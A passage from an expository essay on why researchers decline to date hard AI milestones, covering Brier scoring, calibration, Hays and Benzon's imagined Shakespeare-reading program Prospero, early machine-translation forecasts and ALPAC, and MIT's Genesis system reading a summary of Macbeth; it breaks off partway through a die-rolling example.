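# Why experienced researchers refuse to date hard AI capabilities, and what the record of AI forecasts shows

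## What a dated forecast is and how it is scored

In 1976 the computational linguist David Hays and his student William Benzon published a review article that ended with a fantasy about Prospero, a computer program able to read Shakespeare. Benzon privately expected such a program in about twenty years. Hays would not give a date, and the article used his answer, "We have no idea how long it will take." In *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine* (2022), Benzon credits the refusal to Hays and calls his own estimate "a standard number for such predictions".

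Benzon's private guess was a dated forecast, a statement that a named capability will or will not exist by a stated time, with or without a probability. The capability is called the milestone. Examples include reading a play and passing a particular language test. The most discussed milestone is human-level AI, meaning roughly a machine that can do what a person can across most intellectual tasks, though its definition varies between surveys.

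### Two ways of getting language into a machine

The research that Hays and Benzon reviewed was all symbolic AI, in which people write concepts, and the rules for combining them, into a program by hand. Work on machine translation had begun in the 1950s with sounds, word forms and grammar. Benzon (2014) recounts in *On Revising Prospero Yet Again* that by the late 1960s researchers could see they would have to tackle meaning too, which has no obvious limit. The 1976 article used charity as an example: a person does something nice for someone who needs it, without thought of reward. To recognize charity in a scene, a program therefore needs the concept of reward, which is itself abstract and has its own definition, and some idea of what people lack and what counts as nice. Anyone who follows such definitions far enough ends up with most of what an ordinary adult knows about bodies, money,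 promises and families. Researchers therefore long thought that understanding language would take most of human knowledge, which people would have to write down by hand in symbolic AI.

A large language model learns language differently. It is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, which its makers train on huge quantities of text to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions. (John Ladd, who teaches computer science, described ChatGPT in much the same way on a Folger Shakespeare Library podcast.) The model acquires whatever grasp it has of a concept such as charity because the concept helps with prediction, and nobody writes in a definition. This complicates judging forecasts from the 1970s, because a forecaster who pictured hand-written rules was estimating how long it would take to write them.

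### Four answers to "when?"

Benzon's answer was a single date, around 1996. A date alone is hard to mark right or wrong, because "twenty years" could mean that the program would almost certainly exist by 1996 or that it was as likely as not to exist by then.

Giving a probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as "a 50% chance by 1996", removes that ambiguity. A range gives two dates, ideally with a probability that the true date falls between them, as in "80% likely to arrive between 1986 and 2026". A forecaster can also refuse to give a date, as Hays did.

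A forecaster with a complete opinion could give, for every future year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Plotted together, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and climbs, called a cumulative distribution function. Most forecasts give only part of this curve. A probability by a date is one point on it, and a range is two points. A date alone is an incomplete point, because the forecaster hasn't said how likely the milestone is to arrive by then.

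The wording of a question can change a forecast. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers and put their questions in two forms. One asked by which year an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other asked how likely the event was within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent and should have produced the same forecasts, but the choice of form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey. Grace and colleagues had no good grounds for preferring either form, so they averaged the two. Plausibly, many respondents had no settled probability curve in mind before they were asked.

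A range can also be so wide that it is almost uninformative. According to AI lore, John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave the answer "five to 500 years". That range, given in 1976, could be wrong only if the milestone arrived before 1981 or was still missing in 2476.

Although Hays refused to give a date, the article did commit the two men to "not soon". It said that neither practical machine translation nor high-quality computer chess was just around the corner, and added, "Nor is Prospero." But they didn't say how many years "soon" meant, so nobody can say when the claim would have become false.

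### Saying in advance what would count

If someone in 1976 had forecast an 80% chance that the program would exist by 1996, somebody in 1996 would still have had to decide whether it did. Forecasters call the rules for that decision resolution criteria. They try to settle these rules before anyone makes a forecast, because afterwards each side has a reason to prefer wording that favors its own forecast.

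A forecast can be hard to score even when its subject is ordinary. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the bettors had not settled what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Precise wording can instead produce a clear result that doesn't match what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no". Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities, therefore tells question writers in its *Question writing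 and submission guidelines* to make a question's title match the conditions in its fine print.

Reading Shakespeare is much harder to define than selling meat. A rule might require correct answers to questions about *Much Ado About Nothing*, such as who Hero is and how she is related to Beatrice. Benzon considers this test and distrusts it because a program could pass without understanding much of the play, as some students do. A stricter rule might have a panel of scholars judge the program's essays, but then the forecast would partly be about how the panel will judge.

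The choice of rule for what counts as human-level AI can move the forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the others a nearly identical question, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and that forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

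*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, describes a bias in the dates on forecasting websites. These sites need a concrete, checkable stand-in for human-level AI. The stand-in is narrower than the idea and so easier to achieve, which probably makes their dates earlier than those in surveys that use a broad definition. The report also distinguishes when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it affects the economy. A computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

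### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, a probability can get a mark. The usual one comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it. In its common modern form, write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Take the forecast "a Shakespeare-reading program exists by 1996". No such program existed, so o is 0.

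| Answer given in 1976 | Score, since no program existed | Score if one had existed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Refusal | none | none |

A forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible score. Hays's refusal gets no score. A scorer could treat it as 50% and give Hays a score of 0.25, but Hays made no such forecast.

The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance and is wondering what to say in public. If she states p, the score she should expect is

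0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

and this is smallest when p is 0.3. She does best by saying what she thinks. If the score were simply the gap between p and the outcome, she would expect 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and her best move would be to announce 0%. Brier had this problem in view. Weather forecasters under older marking schemes could gain by reporting something other than their real opinion, and he wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. Under his, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

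Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here. His worked example has ten forecasts and three wet occasions. The forecaster's average score, halved to match the modern form, was about 0.095. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.21. The forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with this baseline. Weather forecasters can get the baseline from climate records. No such records exist for AI capabilities such as reading Shakespeare, and much of the argument about AI forecasts is really about what to use instead.

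### Calibration, and why one outcome cannot show it

The 80% forecaster in the table did badly. It does not follow that 80% was an unreasonable thing to say.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard account. Of all the statements to which a calibrated person assigns 80%, 80% turn out true in the long run. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident. A single false statement at 70% doesn't show that someone is poorly calibrated, but if someone assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, that person is overconfident.

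So a calibrated forecaster should see one in five of her 80% forecasts fail, and Prospero may have been one of those. The score of 0.01 doesn't show that the person who said 10% forecasts well either, since that person may say 10% about everything. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten separate events and no more than five of them happen. If the events are independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 3% of the time, so the result is some reason to doubt her calibration. But AI milestones often are not independent. A single advance in method can make many language tasks possible at once, so thirty forecasts about such tasks may provide far less evidence than thirty independent ones.

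Ranges can be tested in a similar way. Experimenters ask people for limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, then count the misses. In a review, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside such limits, instead of the expected 2%, so people's ranges were far too narrow. Weather forecasters were an exception, at least when they gave probabilities for events such as rain, which the review tentatively attributes to years of daily practice. Nobody forecasting when a new machine capability will arrive gets that kind of practice.

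Forecasters also cannot vouch for their own calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be well calibrated. This is true even of forecasters who turn out to be badly calibrated, so only a record of outcomes can test the expectation.

Calibration is also only one part of forecasting skill. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose work Lichtenstein and colleagues review, showed that an average Brier score equals the uncertainty in the events themselves, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In Brier's ten forecasts, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The forecaster scored 0.095, so his credit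 must have exceeded his calibration penalty by 0.115.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not extend to long, vague ones. They also say that forecasts of human-level AI have no track record, because it has not arrived. That is slightly too strong, since a forecast of human-level AI by 1985 resolved as a miss in 1985. But the record so far is lopsided. Because human-level AI has not arrived, every predicted arrival date that has passed was too early, and the later ones are still pending. Even a group of forecasters whose dates were right on average would have only misses so far.

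## Prospero, the imagined program that would read Shakespeare

Benzon's private estimate that Prospero was twenty years away is one of the early misses in AI forecasting. The case is useful because someone else considered the same imaginary program in the same year and would not date it, and because Benzon has written several times about why he was wrong.

### How the article came about

Hays, the veteran, had a doctorate in sociology from Harvard and led RAND's work on computational linguistics from 1955 to 1968, according to his *New York Times* obituary, *David G. Hays, 66, a Developer Of Language Study by Computer* (Saxon, 1995). Much of that work was on machine translation. He then moved to the State University of New York at Buffalo, where he founded the linguistics department and edited one of the field's main journals.

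Benzon arrived in Buffalo in 1973 to study English, bringing a puzzle he describes in *Two Disciplines in Search of Love*, a 2013 blog post. The lines of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" seemed to fall into groups nested inside larger groups, which looked to him like the work of some computation, and he wanted to know what it was. In 1974 he joined Hays's small research group, whose members were representing the meaning of texts as networks of concepts. One student was analyzing stories about drowning, and another the ideas of a religious community that expected the millennium. Benzon took on Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, which begins "Th' expense of spirit in a waste of shame".

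He also worked part-time writing abstracts of new research for Hays's journal, so he read widely in the field. In 1975 the journal *Computers and the Humanities* invited Hays to review that research, and Hays asked Benzon to draft the article. "Computational Linguistics and the Humanist" came out the following year.

The article's readers would mostly be scholars who knew nothing about the subject, and it had no room for the technical details of the work on the sonnet. Benzon explains in *On Revising Prospero Yet Again* that he and Hays made up Prospero as a thought experiment, to give these readers some idea of where such work might lead. He adds in *Virtual Reading* (2017) that they also hoped to draw humanists into cognitive science.

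### The poet in the computer

As described in 1976, Prospero was meant to write at least as much as to read. Hays and Benzon wanted a program with enough knowledge of meaning to read all of Shakespeare, but their summary of the aim was to "reconstruct Shakespeare the poet in a computer". The passages Benzon reproduces in *Virtual Reading* describe a store of knowledge and a program that moves through it.

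The store of knowledge was a semantic network, in which each concept is a point and labeled links connect it to other concepts. A bird is linked to its wings because they are part of it. An abstract concept like charity stands for a pattern of other points, including reward, which itself stands for another pattern. Hays and Benzon thought that understanding was, in one sense, repeatedly matching such patterns until a single pattern covers everything.

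The network would have to contain Shakespeare's version of the Elizabethan worldview, or "what the poet had in his head". A modern reader's knowledge would not be enough. In the first line of Sonnet 129, for example, one meaning of "spirit" was a vital substance that Elizabethans believed men used up in sex. If the network didn't include that belief, the program would miss much of the line's meaning.

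The program that moved through the network stood for Shakespeare's skill as a poet. To write a sonnet, it would travel from concept to concept and turn its route into fourteen lines. To read one, Prospero would trace the text's route. Critics normally work out how the words of a poem relate to each other. Hays and Benzon expected that with Prospero, critics could ask how the words relate to a body of ideas that somebody had already set down explicitly.

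Benzon recalls that Prospero was also to keep records of its operations as it read or wrote, which scholars would study to learn how the mind works. He hedges this because he was trying to remember what he had thought four decades earlier, but it fits the stated aim of investigating "poetic knowledge". The records would also set Prospero apart from a program like IBM's Watson, which only had to get the answers right when it beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

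Nobody could have built any of this in 1976. Hays and Benzon admitted that the computers were too small and their architecture too awkward. They argued for starting anyway, because people have to draw up blueprints before they can build a machine, and because early work on any part of the problem would make the next step clearer. In the meantime, Prospero could serve as "a distant beacon". They had little need for a date, since they thought the research would be worth doing even if Prospero was never built.

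It also left the milestone vague. In the closing paragraph, which Benzon quotes in *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine*, Hays and Benzon opened with "when, or if" and asked what a finished Prospero would be. It might write new plays, though they wondered what it would take to match Shakespeare's worst, or it might be a very sophisticated research tool. They didn't know whether modeling a world view would be harder than modeling the way a poet plays sound against sense. Reading all the plays, writing a passable sonnet and writing a passable play are different achievements, and a twenty-year forecast could be about right for one and far off for another.

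### The later version, with readers and critics

Decades later Benzon wrote a separate document about Prospero, which he kept revising. *The Prospero Project* (2014) gives the document's abstract. The program now simulates a reader, and the poet is no longer part of it. Benzon asks which reader it should simulate. An apprentice at the Globe, a Victorian clergyman and a student studying for an exam all know different things, so they would make sense of the same play in different ways. The project would need several Prosperos, or one whose knowledge could be swapped.

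The later Prospero would also simulate literary critics and their controversies. Benzon imagines adding whatever knowledge it would need to produce Freudian, Marxist and feminist interpretations. This knowledge differs from the knowledge of life that a play draws on. Someone can follow *Othello* without having heard of Freud, and a Freudian and a Marxist can agree on everything that happens in it while disagreeing about what it means. Benzon says the revised thought experiment is meant to clarify how studying literature differs from the living that literature is about.

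Benzon values Prospero for the knowledge that people would have to work out in order to build it, and for what they could see it doing as it read. He does not propose it as a way to automate criticism. The critic Stanley Fish had complained in 1980 that linguists were attracted to the promise of an automatic procedure for interpreting texts. Benzon calls that idea a straw man and uses Prospero to explain why. If a program interpreted *Much Ado About Nothing*, a scholar would have little reason to trust the interpretation without knowing how the program had reached it, and with that knowledge might not need the program. Benzon admits in *On Revising Prospero Yet Again* that he had avoided mentioning one awkward consequence. If Prospero were a good simulation of a human mind, people might need its permission before looking inside it.

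Benzon's descriptions also differ on how human the program had to be. *The Prospero Project* describes the 1976 program as one that would read Shakespeare in an interesting but not human way. According to *Virtual Reading*, however, he and Hays aimed to simulate the human mind, with at least some of the same parts and processes. A program could easily fit the first description without fitting the second, so anyone deciding whether a program counts as Prospero would have to pick one.

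By 2017 Benzon had replaced the simulation of a reader with "virtual reading," which he thought people could build. Statistical methods can give every word a position in a space of many dimensions, based on which words appear near it in a huge collection of texts. Virtual reading would move a window of a fixed number of words through a play, from beginning to end, and record the path it traces through that space. He expected the path to reveal something about the structure of the text but not its meaning.

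### Twenty years, or no date

In *The Prospero Project*, Benzon attributes Hays's refusal to experience. Hays had seen what overpromising did to machine translation, and he "knew better and refused to put dates on such fantasies".

The evidence for this story is thin in places. The refusal is in print, but the claims that it came from Hays, and that Benzon privately expected something else, rest on what Benzon remembered almost forty years later. His guess may never have appeared in print at the time. The figure he gives also varies. It is twenty years in a post from April 2014, twenty or thirty in one from the following month, only within his lifetime in 2017, and twenty again in 2022. Benzon has no obvious motive for inventing a forecast that makes him look naive, so he probably did expect Prospero within a few decades, though the exact figure is less reliable.

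Hays's beliefs are even harder to establish. A month after writing that Hays knew better, Benzon wrote that he didn't know what Hays had thought about the real possibility of such a program. Hays died in July 1995, shortly before the twenty years were up. He may have thought that Prospero would take a century or that nobody would ever build it, or he may have had no view. Any of these would be consistent with declining to publish a date.

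Nobody checked the forecast when it fell due. By the mid-1990s Benzon was thinking about other things and didn't notice that Prospero hadn't appeared. Many private forecasts must end this way, with the forecaster learning nothing from the miss because it went unnoticed.

In April 2014 Benzon wrote that he had no idea when, if ever, such a program would be possible, which is close to Hays's position. By 2022 he was again making a forecast of sorts. In *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine*, he says he doesn't expect to see a Prospero in his lifetime, but adds that there is no principled way to speculate about whether one might ever exist.

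### Why Benzon thinks he was wrong

Benzon says in *The Prospero Project* that he underestimated the job. He had assumed that "if we could do language, we could do Prospero", and language seemed to be only one part of what people are. By 2014 he thought Prospero would need to simulate more or less the whole human mind, because a Shakespeare play draws on nearly all of human life.

At the wedding in *Much Ado About Nothing*, for example, Claudio publicly accuses Hero of having been with another man. The main difficulty for a reader is the knowledge the scene requires, rather than its words. A reader has to know about marriage, virginity, family honor, rumor and shame to understand why Hero's own father wishes her dead. The reader also has to remember that some bumbling watchmen have already arrested a man who knows the truth, which is why the play is still a comedy.

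This seems right, though incomplete, and an attentive reader could have found the warning in the 1976 article, since the definition of charity has no natural stopping place. Benzon had a second warning from his own research. He had wanted to write about the 54-line "Kubla Khan" but couldn't make the method work on it, so his 1978 dissertation analyzed the Shakespeare sonnet instead. Someone updating the forecast in 1978 might well have added a few decades.

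The diagnosis applies to a simulation, though. A program that read Shakespeare in an interesting way without working like a person might not need everything a person has. Benzon's argument gives no estimate of how long that program would take to build.

He gives more technical reasons in *Virtual Reading*. Symbolic programs were brittle, so a small mistake could make the whole program fail. They also lacked common sense, the ordinary knowledge people use to fill the gaps in every text. When a messenger tells Lady Macbeth that the king is coming tonight, the audience knows without being told that he will sleep under her roof. Someone had to write that kind of knowledge into the program, which took enormous amounts of time.

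Adding the knowledge then worsened another problem, which researchers call combinatorial explosion. The more knowledge a program contains, the more possibilities it has to check, and the possibilities multiply. If each of 20 sentences has three plausible readings, there are about 3.5 billion ways to combine them. In practice, a program went on computing without ever reaching a result.

Benzon recounts that this style of research had collapsed by the mid-1980s because the hand coding took too long and the programs used too much computing power. In 2013 he wrote of the simulated readings he had once hoped for, "That program is dead." The method that was supposed to lead to Prospero was therefore abandoned about halfway through his twenty years. Even a forecast based on a good estimate of the remaining work would have failed, because it would have depended on people continuing that work.

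Benzon contrasts Prospero with a crewed mission to Mars. Advocates of the mission know a great deal about what it would take, because astronauts have been to the Moon and back and probes have landed on Mars. They don't yet know, for example, how a small crew would cope with months in a confined space. Benzon could say that Prospero would require a good model of how the brain works, but he couldn't say what that model would require.

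### What symbolic AI managed with *Macbeth*

Some researchers kept working with hand-written rules. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) describes a program that Winston's group at MIT built with such rules to model how people understand stories. Genesis handles stories of 20 to 100 simple sentences, and the group spent a lot of time on a summary of Shakespeare's *Macbeth*.

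The summary has 37 sentences, not counting "The end." Typical ones state that Macbeth murders Duncan or that Lady Macbeth has bad dreams. People also gave Genesis 39 common-sense rules and 14 descriptions of larger patterns, such as revenge.

A separate program called START first translates each English sentence into a formal statement about who did what to whom. Genesis then applies its rules to these statements and adds whatever follows. After a murder, for instance, the victim is dead and the murderer has harmed the victim. The additions can trigger further rules. For *Macbeth*, Genesis began with 43 explicit statements and inferred another 38, and the whole run took about 14 seconds. The result is a network in which links show how each statement connects to others. One route through it leads from the death of Lady Macduff to the death of Macbeth:

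| Statement in the network | Does the summary state it? |
|---|---|
| Macbeth murders Lady Macduff | Yes |
| Lady Macduff is Macduff's friend | No |
| Macbeth harms Macduff | No |
| Macbeth angers Macduff | No |
| Macduff kills Macbeth | Yes |
| Macduff harms Macbeth | No |

Some events have no stated cause, and no rule strictly implies one. The summary never gives a reason for Duncan's murder, for example. For such cases, Genesis uses looser rules that can connect events after the fact but can't predict them. One such rule links the murder to three other statements: Macbeth wants to be king, Duncan is king, and Macbeth is his successor. A rule that predicted murder from ambition would be wrong in most stories, because ambitious successors don't usually kill kings.

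Genesis then searches the network for larger patterns. It labels events as revenge when one character's harm to another leads to harm in return, as in the route shown in the table. It labels them a Pyrrhic victory when someone's actions first make him happy and later harm him, as Macbeth's do. The program found nine patterns in all, including a suicide and several kinds of mistake. The summary doesn't use the terms "revenge" or "Pyrrhic victory", so the program inferred both, though the inferences were modest.

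Genesis also uses the network to answer questions about why and when something happened, by listing the statements connected to the event and naming any larger pattern the event belongs to. The answers can depend on which reader Genesis is set to imitate, a small working example of what Benzon wanted from his later Prospero. Genesis is more likely to attribute Macduff's killing of Macbeth to Macduff's situation when its rules represent an Eastern reader, and to insanity when they represent a Western one. Every answer comes from links that a person can inspect, so Genesis also has the openness that Hays and Benzon wanted for Prospero.

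Genesis was still a very long way from reading the play. Whoever wrote the summary had already done most of the reading by choosing the events, replacing Shakespeare's language with plain statements and describing Lady Macbeth as evil and greedy. Six of the 37 sentences state a causal connection outright, with "because" or "leads to". The summary omits Banquo, so Macbeth hallucinates at a dinner but there is no ghost. It mentions the witches' predictions without saying what they are, and it has the wood go to Dunsinane without mentioning the soldiers who carry its branches. Much of the last act depends on prophecies that come true in ways Macbeth had not imagined, and Genesis could not find this because the summary leaves it out.

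Some of Genesis's conclusions would also surprise anyone who had seen *Macbeth*. With its personality rules switched on, it classifies Macduff as vicious because he assaults someone, then attributes his killing of Macbeth to viciousness and anger. In the play, Macbeth has had Macduff's wife and children murdered.

Winston was encouraged that all of the machinery and much of the knowledge carried over to other conflicts, including a 2007 cyberattack on Estonia. This is good evidence that the rules were general, and it also suggests that Genesis largely captured what *Macbeth* has in common with a cyberattack. Winston told a radio program, Studio 360's *Smart Programs Read Shakespeare*, that he hoped such systems would one day matter as much to political analysts as spreadsheets do to financial analysts. But in 2014, eighteen years after Benzon's date for Prospero, he wrote that no language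 system had the common sense needed to understand what it was reading.

More recent work gives a rough idea of how much a symbolic program would need for Shakespeare's actual text. Gordon (2025), in *Automated Formalization of William Shakespeare’s Venus and Adonis Using Large Language Models*, had a language model do part of the job that people once did by hand. The model rewrote each stanza of the 1,194-line narrative poem as simple sentences and added new terms where the existing logical vocabulary couldn't express them. The result had 1,817 sentences, 673 kinds of statement and 847 names for particular people and things. *Macbeth* has more than 2,000 lines, so at the same rate it would need over 3,000 sentences, about eighty times as many as Genesis had. Someone would still have to write the rules for inferring one statement from another.

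The simple sentences also lose much of the poem. Shakespeare's first stanza calls Venus "sick-thoughted", meaning lovesick, but in the model's version she feels unwell. This is partly because Gordon needed each sentence to be plain enough to fit into a single logical statement.

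## The case for refusing to give a date

By 1976 Hays had spent two decades in a field that had publicly missed its predicted dates. People who refuse to predict when a hard AI capability will arrive often start their argument from experience like his. Some go further and argue that nobody could give a reliable date even if the earlier predictions had come true.

### "Five, perhaps three, years hence"

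On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University gave reporters in New York the first public demonstration of a computer translating one language into another. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a Russian-to-English program with 250 dictionary entries and six rules. The *New York Times* reported it on its front page. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the project, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. The forecast would have been hard to score, since "might well" isn't a probability and nobody had agreed which areas were important.

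The details of the program explain both the optimism and what followed. The Russian stem *ugl-* can begin the word for coal or the word for angle. The program chose between them by looking up a code that a linguist had attached to the ending that followed. This worked because the same people had picked the sentences and written the codes. Hutchins, in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that the sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Most of the sentences outside chemistry also relied on dictionary entries that fitted only those sentences, so nobody could have extended the program by adding more entries of the same kind. The *New York Herald Tribune* nevertheless reported that 100 rules would be enough to translate freely with 20,000 words.

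### The committee that Hays sat on

In 1964, after three US government agencies had funded this kind of research for about a decade, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on it. Its members included David G. Hays of the RAND Corporation.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text in another language without any human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. When the Georgetown group tried in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. Another example in the report was a Russian article on space biology, in which one system translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a test with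 physics documents, people reading uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee also printed some of the 1954 output and pointed out that it was easier to read than output from ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had chosen. He is right that it was a poor measure of progress, but it does show why Dostert's date had seemed reasonable. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging", and a forecaster who had seen only those results would have had little reason to expect the trouble ahead.

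The members wrote that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". They added that nobody could guarantee it wouldn't come suddenly, though they thought this very unlikely. They also quoted Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical. But he thought it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and it was "anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained". Ten years later, Hays and Benzon took much the same position on Prospero.

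Hutchins credits ALPAC with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, though Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963 and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Researchers in neighboring areas who had never promised anything also lost funding because of others' promises. The committee's chairman had recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, but Kay (1973), who worked in the field, recalled that for almost ten years researchers could expect a flat refusal of any application involving language and computers, "however modest or sound". Hirst (2013), in *Computational Linguistics*, adds that in 1968 the field's professional association removed the words "Machine Translation" from its name to avoid the stigma.

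The evidence that this is why Hays wouldn't date Prospero is thin. Hutchins describes him as a former machine translation researcher who had become disillusioned with its progress. The committee's chairman wrote that the members had all come to the same conclusions, but Hirst reports that Hays later claimed to have dissented. The only testimony about his motive is Benzon's brief remark in *The Prospero Project* that Hays knew better.

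Hays had no general objection to dates. In *Machine (Aided) Translation*, from the same year as the Prospero article, Hays (1976) advised potential buyers of language-processing systems. He expected the main work of the next few years to be a move from editing systems to computerized dictionaries. He thought programs that recognize the topic of a text were plausible in three to seven years, and full-scale language-processing systems might be ready to install in "as little as ten years" if research and development had good support.

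So he would estimate how many years engineering would take if he could list the steps, but he wouldn't give an estimate for Prospero. Even his ten-year figure depended on a condition that probably wasn't met, at least for translation. Lehmann recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

Hays also warned against treating an early system as the first stage of a later one. He wrote that you can't "make a jumbo jet out of an elephant by pulling its ears", and that sooner or later people have to scrap the whole system and start over. If that is true of language systems generally, nobody can use steady improvement in the current one to predict how long the final one will take.

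### 1.7 Einsteins

McCarthy's "five to 500 years" seems to have been a stock reply rather than the result of a calculation. It began as an answer to a journalist. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old AI predictions, found it first in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said that future work would need "conceptual breakthroughs" and specified "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1978 a reporter attributed the same range to him for domestic robots, and in 1981 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, quoted him as having said four to 400 years.

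McCarthy thought that human-level AI needed new ideas before anyone could usefully organize a large project around it. By the time the Manhattan Project was designing a bomb, physicists knew the main principles, and managers could list the remaining tasks, guess how long each would take and add up the guesses. Such schedules are often wrong, but they at least cover known tasks. Nobody can make a list like that for an idea that nobody has had. Hays and Benzon had a similar worry about meaning. In a line from their article that a reader quoted back to Benzon (2014), they called semantics the key, but said that to use it "we must know in advance something of the treasure".

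Ignorance of this kind doesn't support a pessimistic answer either. Hirst describes how Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work full time on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. Resolving ambiguities often takes encyclopedic knowledge of the world, which he believed a computer could never have. Bar-Hillel was right that this was a hard problem, and Yngve was worried about it too. But "never" is also a forecast about timing, and defending it requires a reason why computers will always lack that knowledge. Yngve's "anybody's guess" was a much weaker claim and has held up better.

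### Why a breakthrough can look distant until it is close

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on the dangers of AI, argued that people can rarely predict the timing of a major advance with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He thought that a researcher who can't see how to do something feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he supervised the first one three years later.

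These examples are only fair evidence. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance that he was wrong, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgment. Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi saying a year later that useful energy from fission, if possible at all, would take fifty years, but he admitted that he had not kept the source. Wright made his remark to his brother, and people repeat it because the brothers went on to fly. Yudkowsky granted that some people had said flight was decades away when it was, but correct predictions like these don't become anecdotes. The two cases show that even the person about to succeed can fail to see it coming, but they don't show how often this happens.

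The forecast for machine translation was wrong in the opposite direction. Dostert had a working program and the problem felt nearly solved, but his forecast was decades too early. Benzon's experience with Prospero was similar. Together with Wright and Fermi, these cases suggest that a researcher's sense of how hard a problem is is a poor guide to when it will be solved, whether the solution feels near or far away. That is a stronger reason for refusing to give a date than Yudkowsky's examples provide alone.

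Yudkowsky also argued that a technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, so an average expert's failure to see a way forward is weak evidence about the date. When Fermi's reactor was already running at the University of Chicago, people outside the project probably still thought a reactor was fifty years off. The argument is most convincing when the leading group works in secret, as Fermi's did, and somewhat weaker when the leaders publish their methods and everyone else reads them within weeks.

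Yudkowsky's last argument was that researchers tend to judge how long a job would take with the tools they have, but the people who eventually do it will have better ones. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a graduate student today to be able to do, in a week, everything the field could do with neural networks then. The most common answer was five years.

Yngve expected progress in translation to wait until a machine could understand what it was translating. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) dates the era of statistical machine translation to a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, whose results slide carried the message "More data is better data". A forecaster in 1966 who correctly estimated when machines would understand text would still not have known when translation would improve, because the improvement came from more data.

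But if people judge the future by today's tools, their estimates should tend to be too long, which is a reason to shorten them rather than to stop forecasting. Yudkowsky was attacking confident claims that human-level AI was decades away, especially when researchers used them to put off work on safety. When he asked a conference panel for two-year forecasts, the panelists mostly fell silent, and he took this as a sign that they had no real model behind their longer forecasts. He expected no clear warning and wanted people to start preparing immediately, so citing him as a reason to ignore the question until the evidence improves contradicts his conclusion.

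### Waiting for a 1

A die can show how an honest forecast might fail to get any shorter as the event approaches. Suppose someone rolls a fair 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, and let E be the number of rolls she should expect to need. She has to roll once, and 19 times out of 20 she is then back where she started, so

E = 1 + (19/20)E

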